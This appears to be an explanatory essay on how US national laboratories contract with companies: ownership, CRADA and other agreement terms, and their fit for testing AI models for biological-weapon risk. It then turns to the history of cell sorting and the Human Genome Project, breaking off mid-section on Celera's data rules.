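# US national laboratories and AI companies: what past public-private partnerships offer AI safety

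## What the national laboratories are and why companies work with them

On July 10, 2024, OpenAI announced a partnership with Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designed the first atomic bombs. They planned to measure how much an AI model helps people with practical biology lab work, because a model might one day give the same help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. OpenAI (2024) wrote that the partnership "follows a long tradition" of public institutions, particularly the national laboratories, working with private companies to turn innovation into progress in health care and bioscience.

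Los Alamos is one of the 17 national laboratories of the US Department of Energy (DOE). Companies have long worked with these laboratories on projects including gene sequencing, cancer drugs and a retinal implant. It is less clear whether that history is a guide to AI safety. A company and a laboratory that turn a research instrument into a hospital machine both want the machine to succeed. But when they test whether a chatbot could help a terrorist, the company supplying the chatbot has the most to lose from a bad result. How much of the older experience applies depends on who paid, who owned the results, who could publish them, and what the public got for its share of the funding.

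### Who owns the laboratories and who runs them

The federal government owns all 17 laboratories but runs only one itself, the National Energy Technology Laboratory. Writing as its director in *The NETL Unique Advantage of Being a Government-Owned, Government-Operated Laboratory*, Anderson considers this a strength because a laboratory managed directly by the government can serve as an "honest broker" of research information. An operating contractor, which is a university, company or non-profit body, manages each of the other 16 under a contract with DOE.

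The arrangement goes back to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb. The University of California ran Los Alamos, and private companies ran the sites at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State. After the war, the Atomic Energy Commission took over the laboratories and kept the practice of hiring outsiders to manage them. DOE, which was established in 1977 according to Power Magazine's *From the Manhattan Project to Fusion*, inherited both the laboratories and the practice.

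Federal procurement rules classify the 16 contractor-run laboratories as federally funded research and development centers. An agency may set up such a center only for a long-term research need that neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as effectively. *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a report for Congress (Gallo, 2026), traces the use of contractors to an old belief that the government is too inflexible to recruit and keep scientists. Many federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply to contractors. According to the Department of Energy's *Office of Laboratory Policy* page, DOE can also replace a contractor without wholesale disruption of the laboratory, and contractors' fees are low, averaging less than 3.5% of annual operating costs.

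DOE replaced the contractor at Los Alamos in 2018 after health and safety problems. The new contractor, Triad National Security, is a partnership of the research non-profit Battelle, the Texas A&M University System and the University of California. The University of California had also been part of the previous contractor, and Gallo cites press doubts about how much would change. So the "public" side of the 2024 partnership was a laboratory that the government owns and a private consortium manages.

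The laboratories vary widely in size. According to Gallo, Ames Laboratory in Iowa spent $38.7 million of federal research money in fiscal year 2024, while Sandia National Laboratories, based in New Mexico, spent $4.6 billion. Sandia, Los Alamos and California's Lawrence Livermore are the three weapons laboratories, which answer to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons and non-proliferation. Together they accounted for about half of the $21.3 billion that the 16 contractor-run laboratories spent. Ten of the others belong to DOE's Office of Science and do mostly open research.

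The privileged position of these centers may be their most important feature for a company considering a partnership. They can have access to sensitive and proprietary government and supplier data beyond what a normal contract allows. In return, the rules require them to work objectively and independently, to stay free of organizational conflicts of interest, and to disclose their activities fully to the sponsoring agency. They may not use their access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts, though this bar does not extend to the contractor's parent organization. On paper, this arrangement is close to what one would want in a neutral tester of another organization's technology.

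In practice, the laboratories have had serious security and safety failures. Two computer hard drives went missing at Los Alamos in 2000. In 2004, the mishandling of classified data and a laser accident that partly blinded a student closed the laboratory for seven months, at a cost of $370 million. Congress's audit office has listed DOE's contract management as a high risk for waste and mismanagement since the early 1990s, though in 2009 it narrowed the listing to two parts of the department, one of them NNSA. Gallo also reports the opposite complaint. In a 2013 joint report, three think tanks argued that DOE had responded to such failures with so much checking and pre-approval that the contractors could no longer provide much of the flexibility expected of them. Both problems matter to a company that lends a laboratory an unreleased AI model, because it needs the laboratory to keep its secrets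 and deliver results before the product ships.

### What each side brings

The strongest reason for an AI company to approach a national laboratory is classified knowledge. An AI company has no right of its own to see nuclear weapons designs, so its staff cannot easily judge which of a model's answers would really help a bomb-maker, whereas laboratory scientists can. Some OpenAI researchers have security clearances, but clearances for a handful of employees do not replace a weapons laboratory's accumulated experience.

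Companies also work with the laboratories to use their equipment. The Department of Energy says many of these instruments exist nowhere else in the world. They include X-ray sources the size of a sports stadium, which show the structure of proteins and which no drug company would build for itself, and reactors and accelerators that produce beams of neutrons. The department's Office of Science alone runs 28 such "user facilities", and the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science* notes that they are open to researchers funded by other agencies or private companies.

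It is less clear that supercomputers attract AI companies to the laboratories. Laboratory leaders offer them to AI developers but concede that negotiations would need to go faster, according to a headline summary on Nextgov's *National Labs* page. The largest AI companies also have vast data centres of their own, so a laboratory's supercomputer matters to them less as extra capacity than as a secure place for government scientists to run the companies' models.

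Companies also work with the laboratories for their staff's expertise. In announcing its partnership with OpenAI, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) said that DOE had the "unique data, leadership computing and workforce" for evaluating AI models. Los Alamos had already set up a group to study AI risks. The claim is self-interested but plausible for biology and nuclear physics, where a tester needs to know what a competent practitioner would do in the laboratory. It is weaker for risks that involve only software, because private firms have many people who understand them.

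In a traditional partnership, the company brings money, manufacturing, a way to the market and sometimes experience with regulators, which a physics laboratory normally lacks. AI companies bring the object of study itself. In July 2024, OpenAI's plans with Los Alamos included GPT-4o's real-time voice system, which the company had not yet released. A laboratory that holds a patent can look for another licensee if talks with one company fail, but only the developer can provide access to an unreleased model, which gives it considerable influence over the terms.

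### Why weapons laboratories study biology

Laboratories that design nuclear weapons also study biology because the work exposed people to radiation. Thousands of Manhattan Project workers handled uranium, plutonium and fission products, and managers needed to know what doses those workers could tolerate. When Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, it told the agency to support research on protecting health and on medical uses of radioactive materials. Oak Ridge began shipping isotopes from its reactor to outside hospitals and researchers that year.

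Research on radiation damage soon required research on cells and genes. To find out whether fallout or a reactor accident causes mutations, scientists had to count many damaged cells and, eventually, read DNA. Laboratories that already employed physicists and engineers built machines for these tasks, and some of the machines proved useful outside nuclear research.

This history explains why Los Alamos has a Bioscience Division that OpenAI could work with. It also makes OpenAI's appeal to "health care and bioscience" better founded than it might seem. The laboratories took up biology because the government had to understand the dangers of a new technology. That early research resembles AI safety work more than the later medical products do, although the commission was studying the hazards of its own programme and did not need a company's permission.

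### The four laws that opened the laboratories to companies

Outside customers could pay a DOE laboratory to do research for them long before 1980. But the laboratories had no general duty to offer their inventions to industry, and no standard contract for joint research, until Congress created both between 1980 and 1989.

The Stevenson-Wydler Technology Innovation Act of 1980 made technical cooperation with outsiders a duty of federal laboratories. The act required them to take an active role in this cooperation and reserve part of their budgets for it, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *Federal Technology Transfer Legislation and Policy* (2026), a legal handbook from the laboratories' own network. Each laboratory also had to have an office that looks for outside uses of its work.

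The Bayh-Dole Act, also passed in 1980, let small businesses, universities and non-profit organizations own inventions they made with federal money. It also let government-operated laboratories grant companies exclusive patent licences. Exclusivity matters most in medicine, where trials can take years and a company will hesitate to run them if a competitor can sell the same product the day after approval. In 1987 a presidential order pushed toward letting companies in general own their federally funded inventions. It told agencies to leave patents with their contractors, as far as the law allowed, provided the government could use the inventions royalty-free. NIST, the federal standards institute, now describes the act itself as letting companies in general keep ownership.

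The U.S. Congress' *Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986* (1986) introduced the cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, a joint research contract between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. Either side may contribute staff, services, equipment and facilities. The partner may also contribute money, but the laboratory may not give the partner money. Congress allowed only "Government-operated" laboratories to sign CRADAs, so Los Alamos, Livermore, Sandia and every other laboratory run by a contractor could not use them.

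The National Competitiveness Technology Transfer Act, which the U.S. Code (2021) dates to November 29, 1989, extended CRADAs to contractor-run laboratories and required agencies to write technology transfer into the operating contracts as a mission. Under the act, the agency must approve both the proposed work and the final agreement, and the laboratory must safeguard classified information. An employee with a financial interest in the partner generally may not play a substantial part in the negotiations. The National Research Council's *Technology Commercialization* (1998) reprints the act.

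The tradition at Los Alamos had existed in this legal form for less than 35 years when OpenAI appealed to it. Congress's findings in the 1989 act concern industrial competitiveness, economic growth and the contribution of a strong industrial base to national security, but not testing a partner's product for danger. A CRADA can include such testing, since it can cover any specified research that fits the laboratory's missions, but Congress designed the incentives for partners who wanted to bring something to market.

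### Commercialising, using and testing

People speak of "partnership" with a national laboratory for at least three activities, and the differences matter for everything that follows.

One kind of partnership commercialises a laboratory's invention. Scientists make something for a public purpose, and a company develops it into a product. The Congressional Research Service (2009) called this "technology push", meaning that the laboratory starts with an invention and then looks for a market, whereas a company would normally start with what customers want. Many such inventions never find a buyer. When one does, the partners may disagree about price or royalties, but they agree that the product should work. OpenAI's remarks about innovation reaching health care describe this kind of partnership, which is also the kind the four statutes mainly serve.

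A laboratory may also simply use a company's product. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) announced on January 30 that the company would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists from all three weapons laboratories. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported that OpenAI was presenting the deal as part of an effort to work with the Trump administration. Anthropic has a similar arrangement for its Claude models at Livermore. In these arrangements, the company supplies the technology, and success means better or faster science. Yet OpenAI again cited a "long-standing tradition" of government and industry working together, for health care, energy and other fields.

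Six months earlier, Los Alamos and OpenAI had announced a plan to test an OpenAI product for danger. In its headline, the laboratory said the work would improve the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, while OpenAI called it a "bioscience research partnership" in its own. The most valuable finding from such a test may be that the company should delay or restrict the product. This work is more like a crash test or a drug safety trial than a patent licence, and it needs terms that a licensing deal does not, above all the tester's freedom to report bad news.

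OpenAI presents the last two activities together on a later page about its work with DOE, which lists the models on Venado next to the measurement of "bioscience capabilities". OpenAI argues there that collaboration lets researchers "stress-test" AI on the problems that matter in their work. This is partly right, because scientists who use a model every day will learn its weaknesses sooner than an occasional examiner would. But daily use mostly reveals wrong answers, while the main danger in biology and weapons work is that a model will give correct answers to someone who would misuse them.

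Combining the roles also creates a possible conflict of interest, because a laboratory that depends on a model for its research has a reason to test it less strictly. Nothing in either announcement suggests that this happened at Los Alamos. The biological risk testing came first, and when OpenAI announced the Venado agreement, it said the deal built on that "successful earlier collaboration" with the laboratory.

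## How agreements divide money, ownership and secrecy

Before a company and a laboratory start work, they sign an agreement that settles who pays, who owns any inventions and who may publish the results. DOE laboratories use several standard types, of which the CRADA has the most detailed terms. A company can also hire the laboratory, book time on an instrument or license an existing patent. A memorandum of understanding (MOU) is looser than any of these. It records an intention to cooperate, and later contracts cover the actual work.

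### The CRADA

A laboratory may not give its CRADA partner money, so it cannot pay an AI company for access to a model or for the engineers who set it up. But it can use DOE funds for its own share of the research, which makes a CRADA cheaper for the company than hiring the laboratory outright. The company's share can be anything up to the full cost. DOE's earlier CRADA order (DOE, 2016) let a partner pay for everything if it also took part in the research. Its replacement, approved on August 5, 2026 (DOE, 2026), requires only that the partner contribute money, staff or other resources. An AI company would probably meet both requirements, since its engineers normally have to help run an unreleased model.

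Each side may keep the inventions its own employees make, and the company also gets an option on the laboratory's inventions. Under the governing statute, section 3710a in GovInfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the laboratory must offer the company an exclusive licence within a "field of use" agreed in advance, such as cancer diagnosis. The company pays reasonable compensation where appropriate. NETL's *Short Form CRADA* (2026), the standard text of the government-run National Energy Technology Laboratory, gives the company twelve months after the laboratory reports an invention to decide whether to take a licence.

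The government keeps a free, irrevocable licence to use inventions from the project anywhere in the world, or to have someone else use them on its behalf. It also has a "march-in right" to force a company to share an invention that the laboratory has assigned or exclusively licensed to that company. The government may use this right only in exceptional circumstances, such as when the company is not reasonably meeting a health or safety need or has broken a promise to manufacture in the United States. The company can appeal and go to court. None of these terms limits what the company charges for the product, and price later became the main dispute over the cancer drug Taxol.

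The rules on secrecy depend on where the information came from. The laboratory may not disclose trade secrets that a company developed at its own expense and brought to the project. Congress set no time limit on that duty, but DOE's model agreement has a blank where the parties can enter a number of years. Information that the project produces is open by default, and the government has unlimited rights to use it.

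The parties can keep results from the public for up to five years if those results would count as trade secrets or confidential commercial information had a private company supplied them. DOE calls such results "Protected CRADA Information". In 2021 Congress allowed agencies to extend the period to as much as 30 years if the information might need that long to reach the market. Under DOE's 2026 order, the laboratory and the company can request the extension together or separately, but must justify it in writing.

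Under the model agreement, each side may mark as confidential the information that its own employees produce, so a company that wants to restrict the laboratory's findings from a safety test needs the laboratory's consent. Federal employees bound by the Trade Secrets Act may still see protected findings without signing a non-disclosure agreement, and DOE can have them sent to its other facilities.

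Either side may publish, but first it must give the other 30 days to object in writing. It must consider any objections and can then publish, provided it leaves out protected material. So the company can comment on the laboratory's paper but has no general veto over it. The parties must also give DOE's Office of Scientific and Technical Information a public abstract at the start and a final report at the end, even if one of them ends the project early. NETL's short form also requires an abstract and a report, but its publication article has no 30-day review.

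The partner must also agree to manufacture substantially in the United States any products that embody the project's intellectual property. If it develops a new process, it must introduce the process in its American plants no later than it does abroad. Cyclotron Road, a fellowship programme at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, tells its participants that they can obtain a waiver if the requirement would make them uncompetitive. The rule made sense for machines and drugs, but it is unclear what "manufacture" means for an AI model, which a company can train in one country and run in another.

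Berkeley Lab's *Conflict of Interest in Research* policy bars employees with a significant financial interest in a CRADA partner from negotiating, approving or carrying out the agreement. Near relatives' interests count too, and only DOE can approve exceptions. The rule would apply to a biologist who owns a large stake in the AI company whose model she is testing, but not to a laboratory whose researchers have come to depend on that company's models for their daily work.

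DOE has 30 days to approve a CRADA from a contractor-run laboratory, request changes or reject it. It can also approve a "master scope of work", which describes a type of project in advance. The laboratory then decides whether each new project fits, without separate DOE approval. In 2026 DOE extended this approach and allowed laboratories to approve more low-risk work themselves. Projects with greater legal, financial, human-subject or national-security risks still need DOE's review. The old order barred laboratories from using a master scope for classified work, but they can now do so if DOE's security officials specifically approve.

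### Sponsored work and the other agreements

In sponsored work, the company is a customer that pays the full cost, plus a federal administrative charge of up to 3%. The current DOE order, *Non-Federal Strategic Partnership Projects* (2026), is meant to give outsiders access to specialised facilities and expertise when private ones are inadequate. A laboratory may not use this work to compete directly with American companies. This limits sponsored AI testing, because private firms also test models for dangerous capabilities. A test that draws on classified nuclear knowledge would set a laboratory apart from those firms, but a set of written biology questions might not.

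That order does not specify who owns inventions. DOE leaves the standard agreements to a separate guide, and its lawyers must approve any waiver of the government's patent rights. The order also sets no maximum period for keeping results confidential. A sponsor that pays the full cost will probably press for ownership and for control over the report, and the laboratory has less reason to resist than in a joint project. DOE approves sponsored work under the same risk-based system as CRADAs. Berkeley Lab's own contracting officers negotiate and accept the awards, according to its *Strategic Partnership Projects (SPP)* (2023).

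A user agreement gives a company time on an instrument or computer after the facility approves its project. As Cyclotron Road explains, non-proprietary access to a facility such as Berkeley's Molecular Foundry, a nanoscience centre, is free. In exchange, DOE expects users to publish their results. A company that wants to keep its results private pays the full cost under a proprietary agreement. The user's staff direct the research, so the user generally owns any inventions they make. User agreements are a poor fit for independent testing because the company draws the conclusions itself.

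A patent licence covers an invention that already exists. The company pays fees or royalties, while the laboratory's contractor or the government keeps the patent and negotiates the terms. The patent is public, so little about the invention remains secret, but the company's business plans can stay confidential. An AI company might license a laboratory's patented testing method, but it would have to run the test itself.

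DOE also has an Agreement for Commercializing Technology (ACT), which an older DOE order on sponsored work treats as separate from both sponsored work and CRADAs. Under an ACT, the operating contractor deals with the company on its own behalf. It can take on more of the project's risk and charge for doing so, and the two have more room to negotiate ownership and confidentiality. That flexibility may help a company that needs to move quickly. But a contractor that earns a fee from the company has a direct financial reason to please it, which is a drawback if the contractor's job is to look for faults in the company's product.

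MOUs have attracted the most attention in AI. In December 2025 DOE signed them with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. DOE's headline, *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, uses a stronger term, but the text of the announcement in insideHPC's *Genesis Mission* (2025) calls them MOUs. Some signatories already had projects with DOE or the laboratories, while others had only responded to a request for information, so a company's place on the list does not show that any joint work is under way. An MOU normally commits nobody to pay and leaves ownership and publication to any later contract.

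The main differences between the four agreements that an AI company is most likely to consider are as follows.

| Agreement | Who pays | Who owns inventions | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRADA | Both sides contribute, or the company pays everything; the laboratory gives the company no cash | Each side owns its own; the company has an option on the laboratory's; the government keeps a free licence | Either side, after a 30-day review; protected results stay confidential for up to five years, or 30 with DOE's approval |
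| Sponsored work | The company pays the full cost and a federal charge of up to 3% | Depends on the agreement; DOE must approve any waiver of the government's rights | Depends on the agreement; DOE's order has no maximum period of confidentiality |
| User agreement | Free if non-proprietary; the company pays the full cost if proprietary | Generally the user, for its own employees' inventions | DOE expects non-proprietary users to publish; proprietary users may keep their data |
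| MOU | Normally nobody commits money | Left to a later contract | Left to a later contract |

### An invented example: a $1 million study

The company, the study and the results in this example are invented. An AI company plans to release a new model in six months and wants to know whether the model would help an untrained person carry out dangerous biology. A national laboratory proposes a five-month study in which volunteers attempt harmless procedures, half of them using the model and half using only the internet. The study will cost $1 million. The company will pay $600,000 in cash and contribute $150,000 in engineers' time and computing, and the laboratory will cover the other $250,000 from its DOE budget.

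If they choose a CRADA, the study is small enough for the simplified version, which DOE (2016) limited to projects of up to $2 million. The company has to pay part of its share before work starts. Under DOE's usual terms, this advance covers the first billing period, typically 30 days, plus another 60 days. With $600,000 spread evenly over five months, the advance would be about $360,000. The federal charge could add as much as $18,000 if DOE applies it to the company's cash.

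Approval could take up much of the schedule. The study involves human volunteers and a question about biological weapons, so DOE is unlikely to treat it as low-risk. A 30-day review would use up the company's only spare month. The laboratory could ask to begin before approval at its own risk. Under the 2016 order, DOE aimed to answer such requests within three business days, and the 2026 order still allows them.

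Suppose the volunteers with the model complete twice as many steps correctly as those with the internet. The laboratory's scientists think the company should delay the release, but the company disagrees and asks the laboratory to mark the results as protected. The company can argue that a private testing firm would probably treat such a finding as confidential commercial information. If the laboratory agrees, the public may not learn of the result for five years, by which time the model will be long out of date. If the laboratory refuses, it can send the company a draft, wait 30 days and publish over the company's objections, but it must leave out any trade secrets about how the model works.

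Under the CRADA, if the laboratory invents a patentable way to score the volunteers' work, the company can claim an exclusive licence to it within the agreed field of use. If that field were "evaluation of AI models", a competitor would need the company's permission to use the method, though the government could still use it or hire someone to do so. A laboratory that expects to test several companies' models should therefore agree on a much narrower field.

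The company could also leave, because NETL's short form lets either side end the project with 30 days' notice. The company would have to cover its costs, and the parties would still owe DOE a final report. But the laboratory would lose access to the model, and a half-finished study might have too few volunteers to produce a conclusive result.

Under sponsored work, the company would pay the full $1 million plus up to $30,000 in federal charges, but could negotiate for much tighter control over the report in return. Under a user agreement, the company could run its model on a DOE supercomputer, but its own employees would do the testing. With only an MOU, the company and the laboratory could announce the study without either having to carry it out. The CRADA is the best of the four for the public because the laboratory can publish its findings unless it agrees to keep them confidential.

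### What the agreements leave out

Because Congress had marketable products in mind, the standard terms do not provide for a finding that the partner's existing product is dangerous. The closest provision in the model CRADA is its liability clause, which requires the partner to cover the government's and the contractor's costs if a product "derived from the work" injures someone. A company that releases its AI model unchanged could argue that the model was not derived from the study. The agreement also disclaims any warranty about the research, so a reassuring result from the laboratory is not a guarantee that the model is safe.

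A company might still use such a result in its advertising. The model CRADA requires the company to get approval before using the laboratory's name to promote a product "resulting from" the project. An AI model that existed before the project may fall outside that clause. NETL's version is better suited to testing because it also covers press releases about the agreement.

March-in rights do not help either, even though Congress mentioned health and safety in the law that created them. They let the government give more companies access to an invention, which is useful when a drug is in short supply, but protecting the public from a dangerous AI model may require giving fewer people access. The rights also cover only inventions from the joint project that the laboratory has transferred to its partner, so they do not cover the company's model.

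A second omission concerns a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it behaves. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's monitoring and retrain it to remove its safeguards. A company would probably treat them as a trade secret, and a CRADA would then bar the laboratory from disclosing them. But the clause has no rules on how many copies the laboratory may make, who may log in or when it must delete the files. DOE requires laboratories to follow their site security plans and allows an additional plan for a particular project, so the parties could set rules for the weights in that plan.

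The standard terms also do not give the laboratory a right to the weights. The company decides what to offer when it negotiates the statement of work with the laboratory. If it provides only the version that customers will use, the laboratory can test how well the safeguards work but cannot easily find out what the model could do without them, which is what matters if someone steals the model.

DOE's model CRADA assumes that the parties will create no software during the project and requires an amendment if they do. Under NETL's optional software clause, a company that copyrights such software must deposit the source code with DOE, and the government gets a licence to use it. It is unclear whether a model that the company retrains in response to the tests would count as such software. A cautious company would therefore retrain the model outside the project, where the laboratory might not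 see how well the fix worked.

The most serious omission is that nobody has to act on the results. The company does not have to delay the release, repair the model or warn other developers. The 2026 order requires DOE's local managers to tell headquarters about higher-risk CRADA activities, but this duty covers the kind of work, not what the scientists discover. If the parties disagree, the model CRADA gives them 60 days to settle the matter before mediation, so the company in the example could release its AI model long before mediation began.

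This gap matters less in medicine, because a company that develops a drug with a laboratory still needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it. No US agency has the same general power over AI models, so the research contract has to set conditions that a drug contract could leave to the FDA.

### Whether DOE has written terms for AI

Laboratories and companies could write better terms. A CRADA's statement of work already lists tasks, reports and deadlines. It could also require the laboratory to send any serious finding to named federal agencies within a week, or require the company to wait for the final report before it releases the model. In unusual cases, DOE let its field offices change the standard terms with the approval of its contracting officer and patent lawyers. So the law does not prevent a proper testing agreement, but the company has to agree to it and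 can take its model elsewhere.

DOE could have made such terms standard in 2026. *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (DOE, 2026) announced new operating rules for the laboratories on August 13. According to Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026), the first phase revised or cancelled about 58 directives, 34 of which are in that laboratory's contract. The new CRADA and sponsored-work orders, approved on August 5, do not mention AI. Their main changes speed up approval and, for CRADAs, allow longer secrecy. The older requirements also stay in force at each laboratory until DOE amends that laboratory's contract.

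DOE has issued special terms for one round of funding under the Genesis Mission, its programme to apply AI to science. GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government Industry Partnership Model* (2026) reported that the president's order called for standard partnership frameworks. But DOE's template for the funding, *Sample OT and Project Agreements for DE FOA 0003612 REV1a*, leaves the division of intellectual property to a separate agreement for each project. The clause for this funding in Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract* makes data from some projects open and normally protects other results for up to five years, the same period as in a CRADA. Companies and other recipients also need DOE's approval for press releases. Brookhaven National Laboratory's matching clause applies only to this round.

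These terms are for research that DOE pays for, so they do not fill the gaps in a safety test of a company's own model. The Genesis Mission also still uses CRADAs and sponsored work. A laboratory official told ExecutiveGov that these make up one of the mission's three contracting routes, alongside a consortium and intermediaries that reach smaller firms.

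## Cell sorting and the Human Genome Project

Fifteen years before Congress passed the first of the technology transfer laws, Mack Fulwyler, a scientist at Los Alamos, built a machine that separates living cells one at a time. Hospitals now use machines based on his to count immune cells in people with HIV. Los Alamos and Livermore also used such machines to prepare human DNA for the Human Genome Project, an international effort to read all the DNA in a human being. In both cases the government let many users have what it had paid for instead of reserving it for one partner.

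### How a cell sorter works

A blood sample contains many kinds of cell, and a researcher may want only one of them. The researcher first labels the cells with fluorescent dyes, usually by attaching each dye to an antibody that sticks to one type of cell. A cell sorter then injects the sample into the middle of a larger stream of clean fluid, which squeezes the cells into single file. As each cell crosses a laser beam, detectors measure how much light it scatters, which indicates its size, and how brightly its dyes glow.

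A crystal vibrates the stream tens of thousands of times a second, breaking it into droplets a short distance below the laser. The machine calculates how long a cell takes to travel from the laser to the point where the droplets form. If the researcher wants the cell, the machine electrically charges the stream just as the cell reaches that point. The droplet keeps the charge when it breaks off, and high-voltage plates pull it sideways into a collection tube. Uncharged droplets fall straight down into a waste container.

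Modern sorters can process nearly 30,000 cells or other particles a second, and more than 95% of the cells they collect can be of the right type, according to *Flow cytometry and cell sorting* (Telford, 2023). These figures depend heavily on the sample. An operator can set the machine to reject any droplet that might contain an unwanted cell, but this also discards some wanted cells. A researcher looking for rare stem cells may therefore accept a less pure sample.

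### From Los Alamos to the hospital

Fulwyler built the first cell sorter to win an argument with a colleague. *Mack Fulwyler in his own words* (Robinson, 2005) transcribes a 1991 interview in which he said his group had measured radioactive fallout in food until the treaty against atmospheric nuclear tests left it with much less to do. The group began helping the laboratory's biologists with a Coulter counter, which draws cells through a small hole and measures how much each one obstructs an electric current, so larger cells produce larger signals.

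A pathologist who used the counter on blood kept finding a separate group of red cells, which he took to be newly formed. Fulwyler thought the pathologist was misusing the machine. Fulwyler could show that the separate group was a measurement error if he isolated those cells, ran them through the counter again and got the same spread of sizes as before.

Mechanical valves were too slow to do this. Then Fulwyler read a paper by Richard Sweet, an engineer who had built a recorder that steered charged droplets of ink onto moving paper. Fulwyler realised that a droplet could also carry a cell. Most of the eight or so colleagues he consulted said the method would probably fail, but his supervisors encouraged him anyway, and Sweet lent him parts. In *Electronic separation of biological cells by volume* (1965), Fulwyler reported that the device had separated mouse red blood cells from human ones.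 In another test, essentially all the hamster cells survived and grew at their normal rate.

The Atomic Energy Commission had first claim on the laboratory's patents and took this one. Fulwyler recalled that any American could then obtain the rights at no cost. The medical equipment company Becton Dickinson licensed the patent.

Leonard Herzenberg, a geneticist at Stanford University, wanted a machine to count fluorescent cells because counting them under a microscope hurt his eyes. He visited Fulwyler in 1967, according to The Scientist's *In Search of FACS*. The Los Alamos scientists did not want to adapt their sorter to fluorescent cells but let him take the blueprints home (Conger, 2013, *Leonard Herzenberg, geneticist who developed key cell-sorting technology, dies*). Engineers at Stanford built their first version for about $14,000 and published the results in 1969. They later added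 a laser, and by 1971 their machine could sort 5,000 living cells a second.

Los Alamos was probably more interested in fluorescence than that. Robinson notes that in 1964 Fulwyler's colleague Marvin Van Dilla wrote to another biologist, Boris Rotman, about fluorescent cells, and that the instrument Rotman bought from the group in 1967 had a fluorescence detector. Auer's *A FACS check* credits Los Alamos with the first fluorescence sorter. Whichever group built the first one, Stanford could start from a working design because Los Alamos had shared its plans.

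Becton Dickinson introduced commercial sorters in the early 1970s. *The History and Future of the Fluorescence Activated Cell Sorter* (Herzenberg, Parks and colleagues, 2002) recounts that the company relied on Stanford's own patent and on advice from Herzenberg's group, whose early work the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had supported. The Coulter company developed competing sorters. Its founder had set up a firm in Los Alamos in 1971 and put Fulwyler in charge. Fulwyler later worked for Becton Dickinson as well.

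Companies were therefore willing to invest without exclusive rights to the original invention, which shows that a laboratory can give away a basic design and still see companies turn it into products. This does not disprove the case for exclusive licences in medicine, because a research instrument does not need years of clinical trials, and Stanford's patent may have given Becton Dickinson some protection.

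Cell sorters became much more useful once scientists learned to make monoclonal antibodies, which are identical copies of a single antibody. Laboratories could then label the same type of cell in the same way and compare their results. Herzenberg's group gave its antibodies to colleagues around the world and urged Becton Dickinson to sell standard ones.

The HIV epidemic then created a large clinical market. The virus destroys immune cells called CD4 T cells, so doctors count them to follow the infection. The review *High Throughput Multi-Omics Approaches for Clinical Trial Evaluation and Drug Discovery* traces the spread of easy-to-use machines in clinical laboratories to this need. Counting requires only the measuring half of the technology, known as flow cytometry, and most patients' cells are never sorted. Doctors also use flow cytometry to classify leukaemias. In 2002, Herzenberg and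 colleagues cited an estimate of 30,000 analysers and sorters in use.

An early effort to automate cervical cancer screening was much less successful. Fulwyler had a National Cancer Institute project to replace the Pap test with automated cell measurement, but in 1980 Los Alamos scientists were still looking for measurements that would clearly separate cancerous cells from normal ones.

### Sorting and sequencing chromosomes

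Research on radiation and mutations had given DOE a reason to study human DNA. In 1986, after a meeting in Santa Fe, the department announced a Human Genome Initiative and began pilot projects at its laboratories, according to DOE's list of the programme's major events. The wider Human Genome Project, whose main American funders were DOE and NIH, ran from 1990 to 2003.

Los Alamos and Livermore already had some of the material the Human Genome Project would need. A cell sorter can separate stained chromosomes as well as whole cells, so scientists can work on one chromosome at a time instead of all 24 types together. The Los Alamos team had succeeded with hamster chromosomes and wanted to try human ones. According to *Libraries from Flow-Sorted Chromosomes* (Los Alamos Science, 1992), the task was so large that the team asked Livermore to share the work. The two laboratories began their joint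 project in 1983.

The laboratories made DNA libraries, which are unordered collections of DNA fragments that other researchers can search for a disease gene. To make a library, scientists cut a chromosome's DNA with an enzyme and insert the fragments into viruses that copy them. Between 1984 and 1986, the laboratories made two libraries for each chromosome. Los Alamos used one enzyme and Livermore another so that the two libraries together would cover as much of the chromosome as possible.

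Each of these libraries required about two million chromosomes, which took a commercial sorter around twenty hours. Mapping the genome required longer fragments and ten times as many chromosomes, so Livermore developed a sorter about ten times faster, and both laboratories adopted it. For this second stage, each laboratory took twelve chromosomes.

The laboratories sent out about 1,200 libraries directly before NIH set up a public repository in Maryland in February 1986. Yearly requests then rose from 167 to 816, and by May 1990 researchers had received more than 2,250 libraries (Deaven and Van Dilla, *National Laboratory Gene Library Project*, 1990). The laboratories were more cautious with the second-stage libraries. They planned to send each one to six to ten other laboratories, chosen from short proposals, and to use the test results to decide whether to distribute it widely or make it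 again.

In 1997, DOE combined the sequencing work of Los Alamos, Livermore and Lawrence Berkeley in the Joint Genome Institute, in Walnut Creek, California. Its staff worked around the clock on chromosomes 5, 16 and 19, according to a Lawrence Livermore magazine. Los Alamos had been mapping chromosome 16, and Livermore chromosome 19, since the 1980s. Other centres in the United States and abroad sequenced most of the rest of the genome.

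### Celera and the 24-hour rule

Until 1998, companies' main role in the genome project was supplying instruments and chemicals. That year Perkin-Elmer, whose Applied Biosystems division made the leading sequencing machines, founded Celera Genomics with the geneticist Craig Venter. Celera planned to sequence the whole human genome within three years, well before the public project's target of 2005. Perkin-Elmer thus owned the public laboratories' main rival while also selling them sequencing machines.

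The public project and Celera had different rules about sharing data. At a meeting in Bermuda in 1996, leaders of the public project agreed to put assembled stretches of DNA longer than about 1,000 letters into free databases, preferably within 24 hours. Celera planned to sell subscriptions to its database. When it published its version of the genome in 2001, it let academic scientists use the sequence for free but limited how much they could download and barred them from redistributing it. Companies needed an agreement with Celera for commercial use.

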